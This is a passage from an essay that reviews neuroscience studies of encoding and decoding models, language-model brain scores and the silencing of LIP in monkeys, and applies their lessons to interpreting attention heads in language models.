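Weichwald and colleagues showed that the causal conclusions that can be drawn from a model also depend on the type of experiment. The variable of interest comes before the brain activity in a stimulus-based experiment, as when the experimenter plays a sound, and after it in a response-based experiment, as when the person moves a hand.

A brain signal counts as relevant in an encoding model if it varies at all with the stimulus or response. In a decoding model, it counts as relevant only if removing it from the full set of recorded signals makes the prediction worse.

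| Model and experiment | Example of a question | If the signal is relevant | If it is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, stimulus-based | Does the signal change when people are told to plan a movement? | The stimulus affects it | The stimulus does not affect it |
| Decoding, stimulus-based | Does the signal help to tell whether people were told to plan or to rest? | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
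| Encoding, response-based | Does activity in the amygdala differ between things people remember and things they forget? | Inconclusive | It is not a cause of the response |
| Decoding, response-based | Does the signal help to predict whether people will move left or right? | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The first row supports clear conclusions because the experimenter can assign the stimulus at random, which rules out a shared cause. Decoding the same stimulus is less informative. Suppose one signal depends on both the stimulus and how tired the person is, and a second signal tracks only tiredness. The decoder can use the second signal to correct the first, so including it will improve decoding even though the stimulus has no effect on the second signal.

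Predicting an output from attention heads belongs in the last row. A relevant head may only share a hidden cause with the output, and an irrelevant head may still affect the output through another head in the regression. The helix fit belongs in the first row. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the numbers in the prompts, so a good fit shows that the numbers affect a head's output, but not that the head adds them.

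These rules assume that two variables are never independent just because several effects cancel. The opposing head described earlier breaks this assumption, because its negative effect on the score exactly cancelled its positive association with the score. It would count as irrelevant in the third row even though it lowers the score. Weichwald and colleagues argue that exact cancellation is unlikely unless something favours it. This argument may be weaker for trained networks, because training can produce heads that oppose or duplicate one another.

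Combining encoding and decoding models can reveal more than either does alone. Weichwald and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 17 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement, and measured the strength of one brain rhythm in six sources. All six varied with the instruction, so the instruction affected all of them. But only two, in sensorimotor and visual areas, improved a decoder that already had the other five. The other four must therefore respond to the instruction only indirectly, through other recorded sources.

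That conclusion relies on a negative result. The decoders were right on 53% to 84% of trials, depending on the person, so they might have missed a weak contribution. The corresponding rule for responses is also less informative, because it rules out only a direct cause. A signal that varies with the response but adds nothing to the decoder could still be an indirect cause or no cause at all.

### Why the fitted weights are hard to interpret

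The predictors with the largest weights are not always the most important. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain why in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*. Suppose one voxel, a small cube of tissue in a brain scan, measures s + n, where s is information about the stimulus and n is noise. A second voxel measures only n. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first, so the second voxel gets a weight of −1, the same size as the first voxel's, even though it carries no information about the stimulus. In the same way, a head that responds only to sentence length could get a large weight because it cancels the effect of length on another head.

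A regression can give an informative predictor a weight of zero, as when the lasso keeps only one of two near-copies. Correlated predictors can also make an encoding model's weights misleading. A voxel that responds only to faces may seem to encode other things that often appear in the same scenes as faces.

Another mistake, which Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the feature fallacy, is to conclude from a good fit that the brain uses the particular features in the model. A model with features f₁ and f₂ makes the same predictions as one with f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. For example,

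3f₁ + f₂ = 2(f₁ + f₂) + (f₁ − f₂)

Penalising large weights reduces this ambiguity but leaves infinitely many equivalent sets of features. So a regression on a head's whole output vector can show that the vector contains certain information, but not that the model uses the coordinates in which the researcher recorded it.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest comparing several models and interpreting their accuracy instead of their weights. Even a bad model can explain a significant share of the variance if it has enough parameters.

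### Replacing the brain with a known network

Comparing models by how well they predict helps only if the correct model tends to predict best. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this by using artificial networks in place of the brain. They had noticed that image-recognition networks with very different designs predict activity in three visual areas of the macaque brain about equally well. Either the networks are equally good models of those areas, or the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

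Han and colleagues ran the test on six networks: three convolutional networks, a transformer, a recurrent network and an MLP-Mixer. Each in turn served as the target, standing in for the brain. The candidate models compared with it included a network of the same design, usually trained from a different random starting point. Han and colleagues gave all the networks the same 3,200 images and fitted ridge regressions that predicted 3,000 units in each layer of the target from each layer of a candidate. A candidate's score was the median correlation between predicted and actual activity on held-out images.

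The test was easier than any real experiment, because there was no noise and the right design was always among the candidates. The right design scored highest for most layers, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong one scored higher. For example, the regression matched ResNet18 to CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back. ResNet18 has none, so someone studying it as an unknown brain would have inferred feedback that does not exist. Earlier work had argued for recurrence in the primate visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted its activity better.

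Han and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment, which compares how two networks' responses vary across images and doesn't predict individual units. It always ranked the right design first, sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when they included every unit in the target layer.

Researchers usually want to test a general principle, such as whether the brain uses something like attention, and no candidate model will match the brain in every detail. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers, leaving out any with the same design as the target. The two groups' scores overlapped for almost all layers, so which type seemed right could depend on which networks a researcher tested.

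The choice of images mattered too. Photographs and pictures of objects distinguished the networks better than images of texture and noise did. Sample size may explain some of the difference, because there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 images in each of the other sets.

A model can also score as well as the right model would and still be wrong about how the brain works. AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, for which it is the right model.

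### A simulated fish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a more realistic known system, a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving patterns. They recorded 36 units of its neural circuit and had a language model write and repeatedly improve programs to predict the units' activity. The programs learned from three motion patterns, and the researchers kept back a fourth to test whether the programs worked under new conditions.

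They ran the search twice, the second time with a wiring diagram that showed which units were connected, but not how strongly or whether a connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

| Best program from each search | Without wiring diagram | With wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Average error on the new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in the recovered connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |

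The program without the diagram predicted familiar patterns almost perfectly and easily beat standard forecasting methods. But its average error on the new pattern was 0.14, which is large because each unit's activity lies between 0 and 1. The program also got the circuit wrong. In the simulated fish, one group of units receives its input from an earlier visual area, but in the program these units mostly drove one another.

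This comparison exaggerates the typical difference. Among the 50 best programs from each search, the median error on the new pattern was 0.00833 without the diagram and 0.00030 with it, a ratio of about 28 instead of about 500. The diagram also provided part of the answer, because it showed which connections did not exist. The programs still had to learn the signs and relative strengths of the connections from the activity, and the best program got them right.

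A correct mechanism can also predict badly. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the fish's true circuit without its visual input, the circuit's activity died away. Its prediction error was higher than that of a simple baseline that guessed the average of recent activity.

Researchers who study transformers already have the complete wiring diagram, including the strength of every connection. But a regression of the output on a few heads uses, at most, the weights that convert each head's output into logits.

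### What language models predict in the brain

In 2021, an influential study reported that GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, could account for all the predictable variation in one set of brain scans of people reading. The study presented this as evidence that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. Researchers call a model's accuracy at predicting brain activity its brain score. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the study's three datasets to find out what the scores measured.

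Feghhi and colleagues first found a problem with the held-out data. In the scans, people had read short passages one sentence at a time, and scans taken close together in time tend to look alike. The earlier study had divided the sentences at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both the training and the test data. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were taken, with no information about language. With random division, this model predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did.

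Keeping each passage entirely in either the training or the test data removed this advantage and nearly reversed the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers. The middle layers now predicted best, instead of the early and late ones.

Feghhi and colleagues then asked how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success simpler features could explain. They measured this as

share = 1 − (R² of baseline and GPT-2 XL together − R² of baseline alone) / R² of GPT-2 XL alone

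If adding GPT-2 XL to the baseline doesn't improve the prediction, the share is 100%. The table shows how the share grew in the two reading experiments as the baseline gained features.

| Features in the baseline | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
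| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

A static word embedding represents a word with the same vector wherever it appears. So features that mostly ignore context accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained. The features for sentence structure came from GPT-2 XL itself, which makes the last row less striking.

An untrained GPT-2 XL had also predicted brain activity surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer design itself is brain-like. But sentence length and position accounted for 98% of this model's success in one experiment and all of it in the other. In the second dataset, recorded from electrodes on the brain's surface, a word's position in its sentence accounted for about 82% of what the trained model explained. In the third, where people listened to stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance once the test data were properly separated from the training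 data.

These datasets are small, and Feghhi and colleagues say that the gap between simple and complex features could be much larger with more data from each person. In the reading experiments, GPT-2 XL alone had an average R² of only 0.03 to 0.04, without correction for noise in the scans.

### Evidence that training on language matters

Simple features do not make the brain scores meaningless. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared models trained on text with models trained on protein sequences. All of them were transformers trained to fill in missing tokens. On a scale where 1 is the best score that noise in the scans allows, the protein models scored 0.03 or less and the weakest text model scored 0.23. So neither the transformer design nor the training task was enough to produce the text models' higher scores.

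Parra's result is compatible with the reanalysis of GPT-2 XL. A protein model has never learned what words mean, so static word meanings could account for much of the difference between protein models and text models. Parra also used one of the same sets of brain scans as the reanalysis, and does not state whether the data split kept sentences from the same passage together. If it did not, text models would probably have benefited more than protein models, because sentences from the same passage share a topic.

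Removing information about word order from Parra's models lowered their brain scores by as much as 0.4. Parra takes this to show that the structure of language matters. The drop could also mean that position itself predicts brain activity, as it did in the electrode recordings.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested the role of context directly. They used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and tested only on whole sections of the story left out of the fit. Language models predicted activity in many of the same brain areas in all three languages, so the scores reflect something that generalises beyond one language.

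But embeddings that took the surrounding words into account did not consistently beat static ones, although they explained some additional variation. The scores also changed little from layer to layer, even though the layers' representations differed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that successive layers match successive stages of processing in the brain. However, the models received only one sentence of context at a time, and longer passages might have given the contextual embeddings more of an advantage.

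*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a much stricter set of tests to three other collections of recordings. The language model's features had to predict brain activity better than controls such as random features of the same size and the model's own features shifted in time. Jia also applied three further tests, including a comparison with how consistent the brain recordings were with one another. The model improved on a basic baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but none passed once Jia added the stricter controls, which accounted for the apparent match in all 146 of the final combined comparisons.

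Jia also tried cases where a match should exist, to check that the tests could be passed. Artificial data with a planted signal passed all four. For one of the tests, Jia replaced the language model with brain recordings. Repeated recordings passed in one dataset, but recordings from different people failed in another. A language model's failure in that second dataset is therefore weak evidence against it, since other people's brain recordings failed too. Jia does not present the results as a general verdict on language models.

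Together, these studies suggest that training on text gives a model information that helps predict the brain's response to language, and that much of this information concerns individual words. They provide little evidence that the brain and the model process sentences in the same way.

### What a fit can rule out

There is a good argument for encoding models even if one high score cannot establish a mechanism. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that an encoding model turns a theory into detailed predictions. An encoding model of vision, for example, must predict how every measured part of a brain region will respond to a new image. Many theories could fail this test, and comparing them on the same data can eliminate some.

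In Han and colleagues' comparison with macaque recordings, the scores did distinguish between models for V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The three best networks all had known properties of V1 built in, and they clearly outperformed the others.

Causal theories can also fail tests of prediction. Weichwald and colleagues discuss the claim that the amygdala strengthens memories by changing activity in the hippocampus. If this is the only route, amygdala activity should correlate with memory but should not improve the prediction of memory once hippocampal activity is known. If it does improve the prediction, either there is another route or the measurement of the hippocampus is too noisy. If it doesn't, the result is consistent with the claim, but also with the hippocampus driving both the amygdala and memory.

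A failed fit is evidence against a theory only if the test included the inputs the theory requires. Otherwise a researcher could reject a correct mechanism, as could happen if the fish's circuit were tested without its visual input. For attention heads, a failure is easiest to interpret when the predictors are the heads' own terms in the logit sum. A claim that five heads supply nearly all the variation in the Mary–John score is wrong if those heads' terms account for little of it on new prompts.

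Kriegeskorte and Douglas also view decoding models that predict behaviour more favourably than those that predict a stimulus. Models that predict behaviour run in the same direction as the brain's processing, so researchers can treat them as simplified models of how the brain produces the behaviour. A regression from heads to output has the same advantage, but by Weichwald and colleagues' rules it is still inconclusive about causes.

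### Controls that carry over to attention heads

Simple baselines are the easiest control to borrow from neuroscience. For the Mary–John prompts, a baseline could include the sentence template, prompt length and how common each name is. Suppose the baseline predicts the score with an R² of 0.70, the five heads reach 0.90, and both together reach 0.92. By the formula that Feghhi and colleagues used, the baseline accounts for 1 − (0.92 − 0.70)/0.90, or about 76%, of the variance that the heads explain.

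This would show that most of the fit reflects differences between kinds of sentence, which reveals little about how the model chooses between the names. It would not rule out a role for the heads, because the template might affect the score through them. The researcher should also keep all prompts from one template together when splitting the data, for the same reason that Feghhi and colleagues kept passages together.

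A researcher can test the method by running the regression on a small transformer whose computation is already known, such as one in which an MLP adds two numbers and a later head copies the result. If the method wrongly attributes the addition to the head, it could make the same mistake in a large model. The test network should also contain redundant and opposing heads. As Jia's planted signal suggests, the researcher can also include a head that does compute something and check whether the method can recognise it.

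Shifted inputs are most useful when competing explanations predict different results for them. Han and colleagues recommend designing stimuli for this purpose instead of measuring overall fit on a general collection of stimuli. For example, to find out whether a network combines information across a whole image, they suggest checking whether distant parts of the image interact. For the Mary–John prompts, a researcher who suspects that the heads respond only to word order could swap the order of the names while keeping the same answer. If the heads' predictions change with the order and the model's output doesn't, the original fit depended on a coincidence in the prompts.

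## What happened when neurons that predict choices were silenced

Neuroscientists can also test predictive neurons directly by silencing them and checking whether the animal's choices change. The best-known case is the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of a monkey's brain that helps direct the eyes. LIP neurons predict certain decisions unusually well, yet when researchers silenced them in 2016, the decisions hardly changed. A later study found a clear effect, but it disappeared within a few hundred trials.

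### Judging which way the dots move

In the standard task, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots and reports their overall direction by looking at one of two targets. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* explains that only some of the dots move together, while the rest reappear at random positions. The share that move together, called the motion coherence, sets the difficulty. At zero coherence there is no right answer, but the monkey still has to choose.

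Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion in a particular direction. An LIP neuron responds to a particular place where the monkey might look. If one of the targets is in that place, the neuron's firing rises gradually on trials when the monkey will choose that target, and it rises faster when the motion is stronger. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (Stine, Trautmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that the firing reaches about the same rate each time just before the eyes move. Neurons that added up evidence until it reached a threshold would behave this way, so many researchers thought that MT supplied the evidence and LIP turned it into a decision.

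### How well one neuron predicts a choice

Choice probability measures how closely a neuron's firing is related to the choice when the stimulus stays the same. Urai and Murphy (2016), in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, trace it to a study of MT in the 1990s. It is the AUROC from earlier sections, applied to a single neuron: the chance that the neuron fired more on a trial where the monkey chose the option the neuron favours than on a trial where the monkey chose the other. A value of 0.5 means the firing does not predict the choice.

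Suppose that the choice depends on whether some internal total is positive or negative, and that the total and the neuron's firing are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ. Then

choice probability = 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(ρ/√2)

A neuron with a choice probability of 0.70 would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the total, so it would account for about 19% of the total's variance. By that measure, five heads with an R² of 0.9 predict far better than a typical LIP neuron.

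A neuron can have a high choice probability without affecting the choice, because neurons share noise. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* (Parker, 2013) cites correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 between pairs of neurons during the motion task, and models in which 50 to 100 neurons drive the decision. Suppose the average of 100 neurons determines the decision, and every pair has a correlation of 0.15. Each of these neurons then has a choice probability of 0.68. Another neuron with the same correlation to each of the 100, but no influence on the decision, would have a choice probability of 0.67. If the noise were independent, the values would be 0.55 and 0.50, so most of the signal in this example comes from shared noise.

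*Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* (Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis, 2014) describes the uninvolved neuron as an extreme case. It also discusses theoretical work showing that choice probabilities can reflect both how the brain uses the neurons and how their noise is correlated. In the example, though, a researcher would have to distinguish 0.68 from 0.67.

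### Signals that arrive from elsewhere

Feedback is another possible source of the correlation between firing and choice. A monkey that expects the dots to move left may choose left more often, and the same expectation may raise the firing of neurons that prefer leftward motion. A decision the monkey has already made could also affect these neurons.

In *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, Nienborg and Cumming (2009) tested for feedback in another visual area, V2. Two monkeys judged whether a pattern that kept changing in depth was nearer or farther than its surroundings. They relied mostly on what they saw early in each two-second trial. If choice probability reflected only the neurons' influence on the choice, it should have fallen as the trial went on, but it levelled off after about half a second. Choice probability was also lower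 when a larger reward was available, although the monkeys then made more use of the stimulus. Nienborg and Cumming conclude that feedback contributes to choice probability, but accept that a complex enough pattern of correlations among neurons might also explain the results.

*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing, into MT or another visual area, V4. Electrical fluctuations continued there because they partly reflect signals arriving from other areas. Fluctuations at 30–70 Hz predicted the choice about as well after the injection as before, with choice probability going from 0.526 to 0.521. At 70–150 Hz, the choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501, no better than chance. These are small effects from 14 sessions, but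 a signal that continues when the local neurons are silent must come from somewhere else. Its source might drive the choice by another route, as in the shared-cause model.

Not every shared influence would produce a choice signal. In *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex* (2019), Macke and Nienborg point out that a general change in motivation would affect neurons that prefer left and neurons that prefer right alike, so it would not make each group fire more for its own direction. They also describe neurons in another motion area that fired more when the monkey chose against their preferred direction. Electrically stimulating these neurons pushed choices towards their preferred direction, so their effect was the opposite of what their choice signal suggested, as with the opposing heads described earlier.

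### The better predictor seemed not to matter

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced each area with muscimol. The monkeys judged the overall direction of a grid of small striped patches, which let the researchers measure how much weight the monkeys gave to each part of the trial. In every session, the researchers used an electrode array to confirm that the targeted neurons had stopped firing.

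| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

Silencing MT badly impaired the monkeys' judgements of motion, but they recovered when the moving pattern appeared in a part of the screen that the silenced neurons did not cover. Silencing LIP had no measurable effect on the monkeys' sensitivity to motion, their preference for one target or the weight they gave to each moment of motion. A loss of sensitivity greater than about 9% is statistically unlikely.

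The injections into LIP did affect another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two targets for the same reward. They chose the target on the side opposite the injection about 9% less often, so the drug was strong enough to change some behaviour. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear critical for decisions about motion and may reflect secondary processes.

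The researchers also checked whether other areas had taken over. Performance did not change within a session or across sessions. In 13 sessions they measured it while infusing the drug, and again saw no effect. Placing both targets on the affected side, to reduce any help from the other hemisphere, made no clear difference either. But they accepted that other areas might be doing the same work in parallel, in which case LIP might still contribute to choices even though it was not necessary for them.

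### An effect that faded

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that compensation had hidden an effect. They mapped the relevant part of LIP in four monkeys, then, in one hemisphere, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as earlier studies had. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three received muscimol, and the fourth had LIP neurons genetically modified so that another drug, clozapine, would suppress them.

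In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they chose correctly on about 60% of trials when the evidence favoured that target, compared with 80% to 100% when it favoured the other. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. The decline was statistically clear in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth.

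Studying only sessions that began with a clear bias probably exaggerates the decline, because chance will have enlarged some of those biases. But a decline that continued for hundreds of trials is hard to explain by chance alone.

The initial bias also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol. Jeurissen and colleagues detected no such change in the monkey that received clozapine, but they varied the dose between sessions, which could have hidden one.

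The recovery seems to have been specific to the task. At the end of sessions, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side of the mouth. Both monkeys still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side, even though the bias in their trained task had faded.

### Do the two studies agree?

Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that Katz and colleagues silenced only some of the relevant neurons, and that others nearby quickly compensated. The injection volumes fit this account. Katz and colleagues injected 5 to 12 microlitres, whereas Jeurissen and colleagues typically injected 20 at a similar concentration, and saw no effect in the one session where they used only 8. However, that was the monkey's fourth session, and the bias was already weakening by then.

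They also suggest that the striped patches were so conspicuous that the monkeys had little need to add up evidence over time. This is less convincing as a full explanation, because Katz and colleagues also found no disruption in a few sessions with ordinary moving dots. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* reports a third possibility, from a group that impaired judgements of visual patterns by silencing LIP. On this view, the 2016 study tested LIP's role in planning the eye movement, not in interpreting the image.

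The compensation account is plausible but unproven. If compensation hid the effect in 2016, it must have been fast enough to prevent any detectable effect even while the drug was taking hold. A direct test would compare small and large injections from the first trial onward, in monkeys whose LIP had never been silenced.

### What a deficit can show

Jeurissen and colleagues caution, based on this history, that a null result does not rule out a causal role for the silenced tissue, because other tissue may compensate. They also caution that a deficit does not necessarily implicate the silenced tissue, since silencing one area can disrupt others that depend on its signals.

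Even when the silenced area is responsible for the deficit, its role may be more general than its recorded activity suggests. LIP and a neighbouring area contain neurons whose firing varies with the number of objects on a screen. In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017) silenced each area in two monkeys. This impaired the monkeys' ability to compare numbers and their ability to compare colours to a similar degree.

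The bias in the 2022 study doesn't show that LIP accumulates evidence, because silencing had inconsistent effects on sensitivity and the bias resembled what would happen if one target had become less valuable or less likely to be correct. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen, 2018) reports a similar bias in a task with no evidence to accumulate. With LIP silenced, two monkeys choosing freely between equally rewarded targets looked towards the affected side 23% to 36% less often, though they could still look there when instructed.

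A specific pattern of effects is more informative. Stine and colleagues compared LIP with the superior colliculus, a deeper brain structure that helps trigger eye movements. Average activity looks similar in the two areas, and both predict the choice. But on single trials, LIP activity drifted up and down like a running total, while the colliculus produced sudden bursts. They proposed that the colliculus detects when there is enough evidence to stop.

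If so, partly silencing it on one side should raise the amount of evidence needed for the corresponding choice. The monkeys should make that choice less often and more slowly, but their decisions should become more sensitive to the motion because they would rest on more evidence. Stine and colleagues found all three effects. General damage would explain the first two but would probably not improve sensitivity.

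### From monkeys to attention heads

Both cautions apply to attention heads, as does the mismatch between prediction and importance. LIP activity predicted the choice better than MT activity did, but silencing LIP affected the choice less. The best-predicting head in the astronomy model showed much the same pattern.

In one respect, a regression on heads is weaker evidence than a choice probability. Choice probability compares trials with the same stimulus, so differences between stimuli cannot drive both the neuron and the choice. A language model does the same thing every time it runs the same prompt, so the researcher has to vary the prompts, and any difference between them can affect both the heads and the behaviour.

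In other respects, networks are much easier to study than brains. A 1 × 1 × 2 millimetre piece of cortex may hold 100,000 to 150,000 neurons, according to Parker, and researchers record only a few of them. Macke and Nienborg note that most of a neuron's inputs probably come from cells that nobody is recording. In a network, a researcher can record every activation. The order of the layers also rules out feedback from the output to a head within a forward pass, the single run that produces one token. Feedback is possible only across tokens, because each token the model writes becomes part of the next input.

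Interventions on attention heads are also more exact than interventions on neurons. Muscimol spreads through tissue, and Katz and colleagues could not measure what proportion of LIP they had silenced. They also had to compare sessions that were usually a day apart. In a model, a researcher can replace one head's output with any chosen value, leave its neighbours alone and rerun the same prompt, so any change in the model's output comes from the replacement.

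The biggest difference is in how compensation happens. In the monkeys it developed over hundreds of trials and several sessions, which suggests some form of learning, although Jeurissen and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. In a model, heads compensate within one forward pass, while the weights stay fixed. The model therefore responds to the 500th prompt after an ablation as it would have if that prompt had come first, so testing early does not avoid compensation. The researcher can instead freeze the later components, which no drug can do in a brain. A closer parallel to the monkeys would be to remove a head and then continue training the model, since training could move the head's function to other components.
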